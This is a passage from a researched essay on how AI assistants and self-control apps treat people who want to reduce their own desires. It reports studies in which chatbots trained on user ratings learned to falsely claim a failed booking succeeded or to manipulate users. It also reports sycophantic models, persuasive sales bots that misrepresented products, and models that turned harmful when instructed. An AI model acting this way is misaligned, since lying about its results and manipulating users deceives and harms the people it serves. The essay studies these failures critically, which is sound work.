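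Another setting is closer to Russell's warning. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking failed, and users gave bad ratings if it admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Reducing the desire was easier than satisfying it. A user who gave up the trip would want less, as the fox did when he invented an excuse not to want the grapes, except that the user's excuse would come from the chatbot.

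Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples throughout training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are unrealistic in some settings. Their experiments show that models can learn these strategies during training when ratings reward them, but do not show how often real people's ratings would.

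Evidence from real users suggests it happens in milder forms. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that people often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than questions. An assistant trained directly on those predictions would learn not to ask the shopper whether she wants to resist her desire, weaken it or replace it. Nie and colleagues decided not to train on them directly. Han and colleagues warn that their model for predicting heart reactions, used alone, would mostly reward a positive tone.

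Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that ought to express their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the high ratings may reveal a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but add that people may simply like to defer to someone. The desert monks deferred to their elders on principle.

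Competition for customers can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained chatbots to write sales pitches for electronics, using simulated customers who chose between two pitches. One trained version beat its untrained original in about 56 per cent of comparisons, and real people preferred its pitches at nearly the same rate. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, despite instructions to be truthful. The study measured sales and accuracy, not whether anyone's desires changed. But a shopper trying to want less would face pitches that were more persuasive and slightly more likely to misrepresent the product.

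One remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method in which a language model simulates what would happen after the conversation, and evaluators see the simulation before they rate the conversation. This method would expose a false claim about a booking, because the user would turn up without a ticket, but it would not help Bob, because he would look back on his conversion with approval.

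### Limits on influence

ParetoUD avoids harming any version of the person, but Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes its test and that it would probably often recommend doing nothing. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should decide which influence is acceptable. They propose a system that tries to improve a person's estimated well-being within five constraints. They call the constraints meta-preferences, although a designer sets them and the user may never have expressed them. They represent a person's preferences in four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and identity, and values.

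The first constraint to test on the shopper is a budget for influence. At each step, the designer compares the person's preferences with those she would have had under a baseline, such as no assistant at all:

d(t) = distance between her preferences with the assistant and under the baseline

d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T) ≤ B, and d(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is the total budget and δ is the cap for each step. Suppose the shopper's craving has a strength of 1, contentment is 0, and the craving is measured at the end of each evening. If training ends the craving on the first evening, she is at a distance of 1 from the baseline on all ten evenings, for a total of 10. With a budget of 4, the assistant could not do this, even though she asked for it. It could, however, remove the craving for three evenings and then bring it back, for a total of 3. Because the formula adds up the distance at every step,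 a lasting change adds more to the total than a temporary one, and over a long enough period it will exceed any fixed budget.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula measures how far a person is from the baseline. If the craving fell by 0.1 each evening, the shopper would exceed a cap of 0.3 on the fourth evening, even if the training was gentle. Limiting the change from one evening to the next would come closer to what they intend.

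How much influence the assistant is counted as having depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no help. If the shopper's baseline were a therapist who would have cured her on the first evening, the assistant's training would count as no influence, and leaving her alone would use up the whole budget. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention isn't good enough for cases such as addiction. The designer therefore has to decide whether the shopper needs help with her craving before using the budget to determine how much help to allow.

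A second constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person regrets the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. The shopper's training passes because no other plan could score higher by her preferences once she is content. Ten evenings of buying also pass if she is still craving at the end, since 50 is the highest total possible under her craving scores. Bob's conversion passes too. The constraint usefully excludes changes that people come to regret, but a change can pass by producing its own approval. Despite the constraint's name, its formula doesn't require the person to reflect. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a longer window. This would catch approval that wears off, but a successful conversion might last for years.

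The third constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Suppose the shopper's momentary wants would lead her to buy boots on 90 evenings in 100, but the person she wants to be would buy them on only 20. Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, puts the conflict at about 0.40 bits. The measure is symmetric and falls to zero when the two match, whether her wants come down to 20 or her ideal goes up to 90. An assistant could therefore satisfy the constraint by telling her every night that she works hard and deserves nice things until her ideal rises to match her wants, much as Alice's assistant soothed her worries about food.

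Kanwal and Tran probably don't want this. In their example, a man works long hours to support his family until the work begins to harm them. Kanwal and Tran would have him change his work to fit his commitment to his family. A designer could add a rule to the formula that the lower layer must yield to the higher one. But Huckleberry Finn was right to follow his lower layer and help Jim, so the rule would sometimes protect the wrong ideal.

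Adding up conflict over time causes problems for anyone who is working on their desires. A monk who fasts deliberately sets his hunger against his vow, often for weeks. If the assistant does nothing for ten evenings, the shopper's conflict adds up to about 4 bits. If the designer allows only 2 bits, the assistant has to intervene, but its influence budget of 4 prevents it from ending the craving on the first evening.

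The other two constraints would help Bob more than the shopper. Epistemic integrity requires the system not to make a person's factual beliefs less accurate, at least where those beliefs shape what they want. This gives a designer a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, because conspiracy theories would give him false beliefs, while exercise needn't give her any. It would also rule out lying about a failed booking. But Kanwal and Tran leave disagreements about value outside the constraint, so it wouldn't cover the shopper's mistake, which Epictetus thought was about what boots are worth.

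Empowerment under uncertainty calls for a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. Such a system would not hurry the novice into a vow. The approach is less suitable for someone who wants fewer options, such as a shopper who asks for a lock on her bank card.

None of the five constraints depends on whether the person asked for the change. A designer could add this condition by allowing a larger influence budget for changes the person requested. The assistant could then train the shopper but would still have to leave Bob alone. It would also have to make sure that the request was her own idea, since a system that gains from changing people would also gain from getting them to ask.

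## How do today's assistants treat a user who wants to want less?

Last Tuesday the shopper typed to her assistant, "If I ask you for boots after ten at night, say no." At 11:40 tonight she types, "Find me black ankle boots under £90." Tuesday's instruction was her own idea, and the assistant didn't talk her into it. The assistant now has two clear requests from her and can't follow both.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a document on how they want their models to behave, though the models sometimes fall short.

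### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It lists five things for Claude to consider in a request: what the person wants right now, the goals behind it, the standards they expect but don't mention, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their wellbeing. These conflict in the shopper's case. She wants boots tonight, but one of her goals is to stop shopping at night. She may spend her own money as she likes, but Claude should also give weight to her long-term wellbeing.

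Under the most relevant clause, Claude should not encourage people to rely on it in ways that are bad for them, and acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Askell and colleagues treat the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. By the same reasoning, the shopper's message on Tuesday about wanting to stop changes what counts as helping her tonight. If she had never mentioned it, the assistant should just help her buy the boots.

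Other clauses limit how far Claude can go. It should not make "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants", and it should not moralise at people who haven't asked for ethical advice. If it holds back on a task, it has to be open about it. For example, it could not show the shopper three ugly pairs and imply they were the best it could find.

Claude could probably satisfy all these clauses by briefly reminding her of what she asked on Tuesday, offering to save the search until morning, and finding the boots if she asks again. The shopper might reasonably complain that she asked Claude to say no because she knew she would insist, and that a friend who had made her that promise would hold out a little longer. One passage gives Claude some reason to do the same, since it says Claude should scrutinize requests to loosen its behaviour more than requests for more care. On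 Tuesday she requested more care, and tonight's request would undo that. But the passage is about what Claude may be permitted to do, and Claude needs no special permission to find boots.

The assistant's response also depends on which app she is using. A retailer that builds its shopping assistant on Claude can make reasonable decisions about its product without explaining them, so it could limit Claude to its own catalogue. It is not allowed to use Claude against her basic interests, for instance by having it invent a deadline to rush her. But if she gave Tuesday's instruction in a different app, the retailer's assistant probably won't have access to it.

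### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for the GPT models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

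In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old one and quotes a passage that comes close to the shopper's case. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that only seeks immediate approval or one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Instead, the model should consider how the user might respond if she had more information or more time to think. She might regret sending an angry email, or see that the harder choice better fits her deeper commitments. The model can point out such possibilities, but it must not treat its forecast of her decision as "a decision the user has already made".

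That last clause is meant to stop a model from guessing. An assistant that held the shopper to her Tuesday decision would not be guessing, but she has since made another decision. As of October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed a user's later message to override an earlier one, and Mowshowitz finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Read literally, this rule lets her have the boots. But the new version also has a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and someone who says "refuse me later" plainly doesn't intend the later request to cancel the refusal.

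The new rules on memory help with part of the problem. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, a model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. One search for ankle boots therefore shouldn't be recorded as a lasting preference for boots, but Tuesday's message can count as one because it was explicitly about future nights. The model should also separate what a user has said from what it has inferred, and inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions. If the shopper had never asked the assistant to refuse her, and it had only guessed from her returns that she regretted her purchases, it would have to find the boots.

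A model should also weigh the benefit of using a memory against the risk that it is out of date or unsuitable for the audience. An instruction from last week probably still applies, but one from last January may not. If the shopper asks for help with an email to her sister about a birthday lunch, the assistant should not mention her shopping. If she asks why it hesitated over the boots, it has to answer fully and accurately.

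OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also presents a clause headed "No other objectives", under which models should aim to benefit the user, not to increase revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". An assistant that kept the shopper browsing just to lengthen her session would break this rule even if she enjoyed it.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft, which Microsoft put out for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document centred on human control, which Microsoft intends to guide the development of its models from 2027. Human control here mainly concerns whether people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, which is different from the shopper's attempt to control herself.

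The two can overlap when an assistant buys things on someone's behalf. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's document added a similar rule against getting around restrictions indirectly. Suppose the shopper sends an agent to buy boots at 11:40 p.m., and it finds that she has set her card to lock after 10 p.m. On a natural reading of either rule, the agent should stop and tell her rather than look for another card.

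### Do models follow these documents?

OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick notes. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than a hundred statements from published behaviour documents, using the developers' own models as judges, and found differences in compliance of up to 20 per cent between companies. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update that broke a rule already in its Model Spec. The company traced the sycophancy partly to training on users' ratings.

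Even a model that followed every clause might not know what to do for the shopper. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new Model Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. An angry email is an easier case than the shopper's because its sender hasn't left instructions for when she is angry.

### Agreeing with whoever is typing

Researchers have studied sycophancy more than any other behaviour that bears on her case. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models people's accounts of their own behaviour. The models endorsed that behaviour 49 per cent more often than human respondents did. Some accounts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where other readers had judged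 the poster to be at fault, and the models still took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either agreeable or more willing to disagree. Those who used the agreeable version ended up more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

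These experiments show that one conversation can weaken a person's inclination to apologise after a quarrel, and that people may like the conversation that does this. The experiments measured what participants intended to do about the quarrel, but not whether they endorsed the change in what they wanted.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier benchmark by the same group, gave models both sides of a moral conflict, with each party in turn telling the story as the user. In 48 per cent of cases, a model told both parties that they had done nothing wrong. The shopper's wishes on Tuesday and tonight also conflict. An assistant that behaved the same way with her would praise her self-control on Tuesday and her taste in boots tonight, and she might find it supportive both times. This is only a plausible extension of the result, because Cheng and colleagues did not test two moods of one person.

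Steve Rathje and colleagues found a related effect on opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants more extreme in their political views and more certain of them. Participants saw these chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

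If wishes about one's own desires work in the same way, sycophancy doesn't always favour consumption. An agreeable chatbot could encourage a monk to fast, but it could also encourage a girl who is starving herself, or tell a depressed man that he was wise to give away his piano. It would support whichever desire the user expresses in the conversation. The shopper talks about wanting boots most nights and about wanting to stop only now and then, so it would encourage her to buy more often than to stop.

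### What real conversations show

Laboratory studies don't show how often any of this happens. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that severe cases were rare.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
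| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Mild potential was much more common, at about one conversation in 50 to 70. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, where someone would also be likely to mention wanting to want less.

The main risk comes from value judgements. In the worrying cases, Claude told users what they should prioritise or morally judged someone they knew, and the users accepted this without working out what they themselves valued. The shopper would face this risk if she asked whether a sensible woman should want so many boots and adopted whatever answer she got, even if the answer was no.

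Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than usual. Sharma and colleagues looked separately at conversations in which the user seemed to have acted on the result. Ratings were lower than usual when users had acted on Claude's value judgements or used its words as their own, but stayed high when users had taken on false beliefs and acted on them, as the converted Bob's ratings would have.

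The researchers studied only the conversations, so they could not find out what users wanted a month later. Their evidence also makes it hard to tell a loss of judgement from deliberate discipline. One warning sign was that users treated Claude as an authority, and a few called it "Master". A novice who had chosen to learn obedience might address an elder in the same way. The shopper who told her assistant to refuse her was also handing over a decision. She did it to act on her own values, but a grader who saw only that evening's conversation, in which she asked a chatbot for permission to buy boots, could easily mistake it for dependence.

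### The test nobody has run

No published study seems to have directly tested whether assistants tend to satisfy a desire that the user wants help changing, or whether their answers to such a user depend on her religion or philosophy. A few benchmarks test something similar.

HumaneBench, a benchmark from Building Humane Technology, covers attention, empowerment, honesty, safety and long-term wellbeing. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that the benchmark tests 15 models in 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager worried about her body or someone under pressure in an unhealthy relationship. The researchers ran each model with its default settings, with instructions to put the user's wellbeing first, and with instructions to ignore it. When told to ignore it, two-thirds of the models switched to harmful behaviour. This matters to the shopper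 because a retailer writes its own assistant's instructions and could include harmful ones that she would never see.

The technology site Built In describes an example from the benchmark in which a simulated user asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to delete the personal information they had shared. The model replied that it used the information to make their conversations unique, and asked what was worrying them. A single reply doesn't establish a tendency, but it shows that an assistant can respond to a request for less by giving the user a reason to want more.

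*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, has six measures, one of which is whether an assistant avoids trying to change the values a user expresses. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst on this measure. An assistant that scored well on it would be better for a nun who wanted help keeping a vow, and for the shopper on Tuesday. But a high score doesn't guarantee good help for the starving girl, whose stated values are part of her illness.

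Researchers at OpenAI have already used a method that would suit the missing test for religion. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues sent ChatGPT the same request under different users' names and compared the replies. In one case, an older model read a request for "ECE" projects as early childhood education for Jessica and as electrical and computer engineering for William. Differences that reflected harmful stereotypes occurred in well under 1 per cent of cases overall.

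A researcher could replace the name with a line such as "I am a Theravada nun" or "I am an economist", followed by "I keep wanting things and I'm tired of it." Some variation in the replies would be good, because the nun may want a practice from her own tradition and the economist may want a budget. But the assistant would be wrong to assume that the nun wants no boots, or to offer the economist only better ways to pay for them.

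### Asking a machine Buddha

Some developers have built assistants that start from a religious view of desire. In 2021, the Buddhist scholar Seiji Kumagai and colleagues at Kyoto University released BuddhaBot, which answered questions with passages from early Buddhist scriptures. A later version, BuddhaBot Plus, selects a passage and then uses an OpenAI language model to explain it in ordinary language. In February 2026 the team put the system into a humanoid robot called Buddharoid.

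If the shopper told BuddhaBot Plus about the boots, she could expect a verse on craving and advice on how to apply it. This would suit her if she wanted to become less attached in general through Buddhism, but less so if she only wanted to keep her money until payday. Kumagai's team does not appear to have published any trial of whether the system's users come to crave less.

A chatbot of this kind can respond only to what the user decides to type, while Ānanda and Epictetus could respond to the person in front of them. In the scriptures, a nun pretended to be ill and sent for Ānanda, who worked out what the matter was and chose his words to suit it. Epictetus told one homesick student to leave.

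M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton University, objects that spiritual guidance needs a relationship with another person. In a 2025 essay for *The Guardian*, Crockett similarly complains that studies in which AI seems to beat people at empathy compare pieces of text, and so leave out the relationship that makes empathy worth having.

An experiment at Kodaiji, a temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar preaches, gives the objection some support. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues surveyed visitors who had heard a sermon from either the robot or a human priest (*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, 2023). Those who had heard the robot found it less credible and donated less. A monk who tells the shopper that she can live with two pairs of boots may own only one pair of sandals, and his life is part of his evidence. A robot can't offer that evidence, because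 it gives up nothing by having no possessions.

A chatbot can also claim a relationship it doesn't have. In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which told users it was a real priest and offered to hear confessions. After complaints, the group relaunched the character as a layman within days.

People have long learned to want less without a teacher present. Most of Epictetus's readers, for example, have known him only from a short book. Some people may also find it easier to admit a shameful desire to a machine than to a person. In *It's only a computer*, Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people answer a virtual interviewer's questions about their health and feelings. Those who believed that no human was operating it were less afraid to disclose personal information. A shopper with nobody to tell might therefore get some of the benefit from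 a chatbot that the desert monks expected from confiding in an elder. A chatbot also can't order her to water a dry stick for three years, as one elder ordered a monk to do, though its developer could misuse her confessions.

Crockett's objection is therefore stronger for some kinds of help than others. A chatbot can count the days since the shopper last bought anything, or teach her to question an impression, but it is a poor substitute for an elder who has known her for ten years and notices that she has become vain about owning so little.

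### Giving Buddhist principles to the model

In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues propose building four principles from contemplative traditions into AI systems to improve the systems' own behaviour, rather than to help users want less. Mindfulness would have a system monitor its own reasoning. Emptiness, the Buddhist idea that nothing has a fixed essence, would keep it from holding rigidly to any one goal. Non-duality would weaken the boundary between itself and others, and boundless care would direct it towards reducing suffering.

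Laukkonen and colleagues tried a simple version by prompting GPT-4o to reflect on these principles before answering. Its replies scored better on AILuminate, which tests how safely models respond to hazardous requests. It also cooperated much more in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Neither test included a person who wanted to change her desires.

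A model that isn't attached to its own goals could still fail to help a shopper who wants to want less. It might just find her the boots she asks for. BuddhaBot Plus, by contrast, offers her Buddhist teaching through an ordinary language model that hasn't been trained to be free of craving. If a developer designed a general assistant to reduce suffering, and it treated craving as the cause of suffering, it might also discourage desires that users are happy to have. A shopping app might then give unrequested Buddhist advice to someone who loves her boots.

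## Does help from software change what people want?

Suppose the shopper's assistant handles her request well, and she buys nothing at night for a month. She may have changed what she does without changing what she wants. Researchers have tested software that helps people cut down on social media, cigarettes and alcohol, but they have measured different outcomes. A person can do something less, feel less urge to do it, or value it less.

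| Outcome | What would show it in the shopper | What could mislead us |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it less | She buys fewer boots | A lock on her bank card would have the same effect |
| Feeling less urge | She craves boots less when she sees a pair | She may just be seeing fewer boots |
| Valuing it less | She no longer thinks another pair would improve her life | She may say so because she thinks she should |

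A study that only counts cigarettes or purchases can't show whether people crave smoking or shopping less, as a Buddhist teacher would hope, or value them less, as Epictetus would want. A smoker on a ten-hour flight smokes nothing but may crave a cigarette more with each hour. Someone who lost the craving years ago may still consider smoking one of life's pleasures.

### Limits and bonuses

For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram ads. An app on their phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this came to 153 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned two kinds of help, each with its own control group.

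The first was a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people couldn't raise a limit when they reached it. Some could get extra time after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't get any. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes less per day than the control group, a reduction of 16 per cent.

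This take-up is surprising because only 23 per cent of participants had said at the start that they were moderately or very interested in limits. The survey may have helped by guiding people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. Still, participants would on average have turned down $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, so they did not use it just to please the researchers.

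The second kind of help was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour people cut from their use over three weeks. They learned about it three weeks in advance.

| Three-week period | Reduction in daily use, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Before the bonus began | 5 minutes |
| During the bonus | 56 minutes |
| First period after it ended | 19 minutes |
| Second period after it ended | 12 minutes |

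People still used the apps less when they no longer had a financial reason to. Allcott and colleagues attribute this to habit, meaning that using an app today increases a person's demand for it tomorrow. Three weeks of lower use weakened the habit, but most of the effect was gone within six weeks.

They also estimate how much use results from self-control problems, which they define as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance. The 22-minute effect of the limits is a starting point, but habit makes it grow, because a cut now leads to further cuts later. For every minute that people cut during the bonus, they used the apps 19/56 (about 0.34) of a minute less in the next period and 12/56 (about 0.21) less in the one after. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, a permanent cut of 22 minutes would grow to:

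22 × (1 + 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.14 + …) ≈ 42 minutes a day

This calculation is rough, and the full model gives 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of use. A Brookings policy brief (2026) restates the figure as about a third, and notes that a court found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The percentage applies to people who answered an advertisement for a study early in the pandemic, and it depends on assumptions about how habits fade. The estimate rose when Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to match American adults more closely.

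The experiment mainly measured what people did. Both groups also reported that they less often used their phones mindlessly or had trouble putting them down, which is some evidence about their urges. But participants knew which help they had received, and this may have influenced their answers.

The experiment provides little evidence about what people valued. In the model, a limit removes temptation without changing people's considered preferences. The researchers asked whether phones made participants' lives better or worse, but the answers are hard to interpret, because someone who gives up her worst hour of scrolling might truthfully say that her phone now does her more good and still value the rest of her scrolling as much as before.

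### A pause before the app opens

The app one sec makes people wait before they can open other apps they have chosen. When a user taps Instagram, for instance, one sec shows a breathing animation, usually for six seconds, and then asks whether she still wants to open it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023). The users turned back on 36 per cent of their attempts to open a chosen app. By the end, they also tried to open these apps 37 per cent less often. Together, the two changes reduced actual openings by 57 per cent.

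A user who turns back at the pause has felt an urge and not acted on it. If she stops trying to open the app, the urge, or at least the reflex, may have weakened. But she may also just want to avoid the animation.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a later randomised trial of one sec with 269 teenagers. After two weeks of normal use, they spent four weeks in one of three groups. The first group had to wait six seconds each time they opened a social media app. The second had to enter how long they planned to stay. The third had to choose icons to show why they wanted the app and how they felt, but only on every fifth opening. Daily use fell by 36 per cent with waiting and 31 per cent with planning, but hardly changed with the icons.

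The trial doesn't show that a question works less well than a delay, because the teenagers questioned their impressions on one opening in five. Epictetus might have expected more from the questions, since questioning impressions was his main exercise, but he told students to do it all the time.

The teenagers' satisfaction with social media, their well-being and their sense of control did not change over the experiment. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority counts this as a success, because the teenagers cut their use without enjoying it less. The result would be less encouraging for someone who wanted social media to matter less to her. Every group in the trial received an intervention, but use in the question group stayed fairly level, so the season or the school term probably doesn't explain the drop in the others. Of 400 teenagers recruited, 269 provided usable data and 208 completed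 the final survey.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed an average of 13.4 weeks of records from 1,039 people who already used the app one sec. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off, but people also became less likely to turn back at the pause.

That second trend has two plausible explanations, and users' comments support both. One user said they used to tap apps mindlessly but now usually had a purpose, so they had less reason to turn back. Another had become so used to waiting through the animation that it no longer stopped them. Only the first user has changed in something like the way the shopper hopes to.

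The records also suggest that urges return. About 27 per cent of users stopped using one sec for two days or more at least once, most often starting on a Friday. Attempts to open apps rose just before these breaks, were high when people came back, and then quickly fell. Haliburton and colleagues infer that people used the apps more during the breaks, when one sec was recording nothing. The data exclude anyone who abandoned one sec before the researchers advertised the study inside it, so the true share of users who stopped is probably higher.

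Only 0.3 per cent of the attempts in these records involved shopping apps, so the results may not apply to the shopper. One user had set up the pause for Amazon "to see if I save money", but did not yet know whether it worked.

The people who make one sec have also done much of the research on it. Its developer, Frederik Riedel, co-wrote both papers and collaborated on the Danish trial, and David Grüning is the app's lead scientist. According to the one sec website, the app significantly improves life satisfaction, but the Danish trial found no change in well-being.

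A trial of another app, Wellspent, did have a control group. Wellspent shows a full-screen message when users reach a limit they set. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes*, users spent less time on the apps that troubled them most. They did not become more confident in their self-control, which suggests that they relied on the messages.

### Chatbots that ask for reasons

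A limit or a pause works the same way whatever a person thinks of her desire. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method, instead draws out her own reasons to change. Rather than lecture, counsellors ask open questions, restate the answers, and connect the change to what she cares about. The method could in principle affect what she values, though it also steers her in a direction the counsellor has chosen.

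In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot of this kind built on GPT-4o. They paid 106 smokers to talk to it once, typically for about 19 minutes. The smokers answered three questions on a 0-to-10 scale before the conversation and again a week later.

| Question | Before | A week later | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
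| How important is it to quit? | 5.7 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| How confident are you that you would succeed? | 2.8 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| How ready are you to quit now? | 5.2 | 5.5 | +0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Because of rounding, the first change does not quite match the averages beside it.

The study had no control group, so the large gain in confidence, which other research has found predicts quitting, may not be due to the software. Ali and colleagues had picked these smokers from a group of 159 mainly because their confidence was low, and people who give an unusually low score one day tend to give a higher one next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Some smokers may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because they were being paid.

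None of the three questions measures craving. The one about the importance of quitting comes closest to measuring what smokers value, and its rating rose by half a point. But a smoker can decide that quitting matters more, perhaps for the sake of his children, and still value cigarettes as much as before.

*New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that use motivational interviewing, found that most of its 15 studies were early tests and only three were randomised trials. Two of those trials compared a motivational chatbot with a confrontational one, so they can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Tests of chatbots based on language models have often been small. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week pilot with 23 smokers that tested whether such a service was practical and acceptable.

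There is better evidence that conversational software in general helps people stop smoking. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 58,796 people. Those who had a conversational program were 29 per cent more likely to be abstinent at six months. If 10 smokers in 100 would have quit without it, about 13 would quit with it. The programs varied widely, from animated characters to chatbots in group chats, so the figure is a poor guide to what current language models can do.

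Abstinence is also weak evidence about the smokers' urges. In *Chatting your way to quitting*, 18.6 per cent of participants stayed abstinent throughout the study period, and participants reported less craving. But the study had no control group, and nicotine cravings usually fade after people quit, even without a chatbot.

A trial in China measured both drinking and craving in patients being treated for alcohol problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)*, randomly assigned 93 hospital patients to usual treatment alone or usual treatment plus ten sessions with a virtual therapist. The sessions drew on motivational interviewing, cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. Clinicians had written everything the virtual therapist said in advance, so it was not a language model.

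After the patients went home, craving rose in both groups, but it rose less among those who had used the virtual therapist. The difference was about 1.8 points on a ten-point scale after one month and 2.0 after three. These patients also relapsed less often in the first month, though this result depended on how the researchers counted patients they could no longer reach. By three months, the groups did not differ in relapse. The software limited the rise in craving but had no detectable lasting effect on drinking, the reverse of what a card lock does for the shopper.

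The patients could use the program only in hospital, so they lost access to it just as they returned to the places where they used to drink. Li and colleagues suggest that the program may need to continue after discharge.

### Mindfulness and Stoic training

Mindfulness teachers ask people to watch a craving without acting on it or trying to push it away. Demina, Petit and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness interventions for craving reduction in substance use disorders and behavioral addictions*, pooled 17 randomised trials covering 1,228 people. Mindfulness training reduced craving by 0.70 standard deviations compared with the control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with training had weaker cravings than about 76 per cent of people without it.

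The results varied so much between trials that Demina and colleagues don't trust this average. They rate the evidence as low-quality, and the plausible range for the effect runs from small (0.26) to very large (1.15). Some control groups received a well-matched alternative, such as a support group that met for the same length of time, while others got little more than their usual treatment. Many people also dropped out. In one trial with smokers, only 29 of the 86 people who started provided results at the end.

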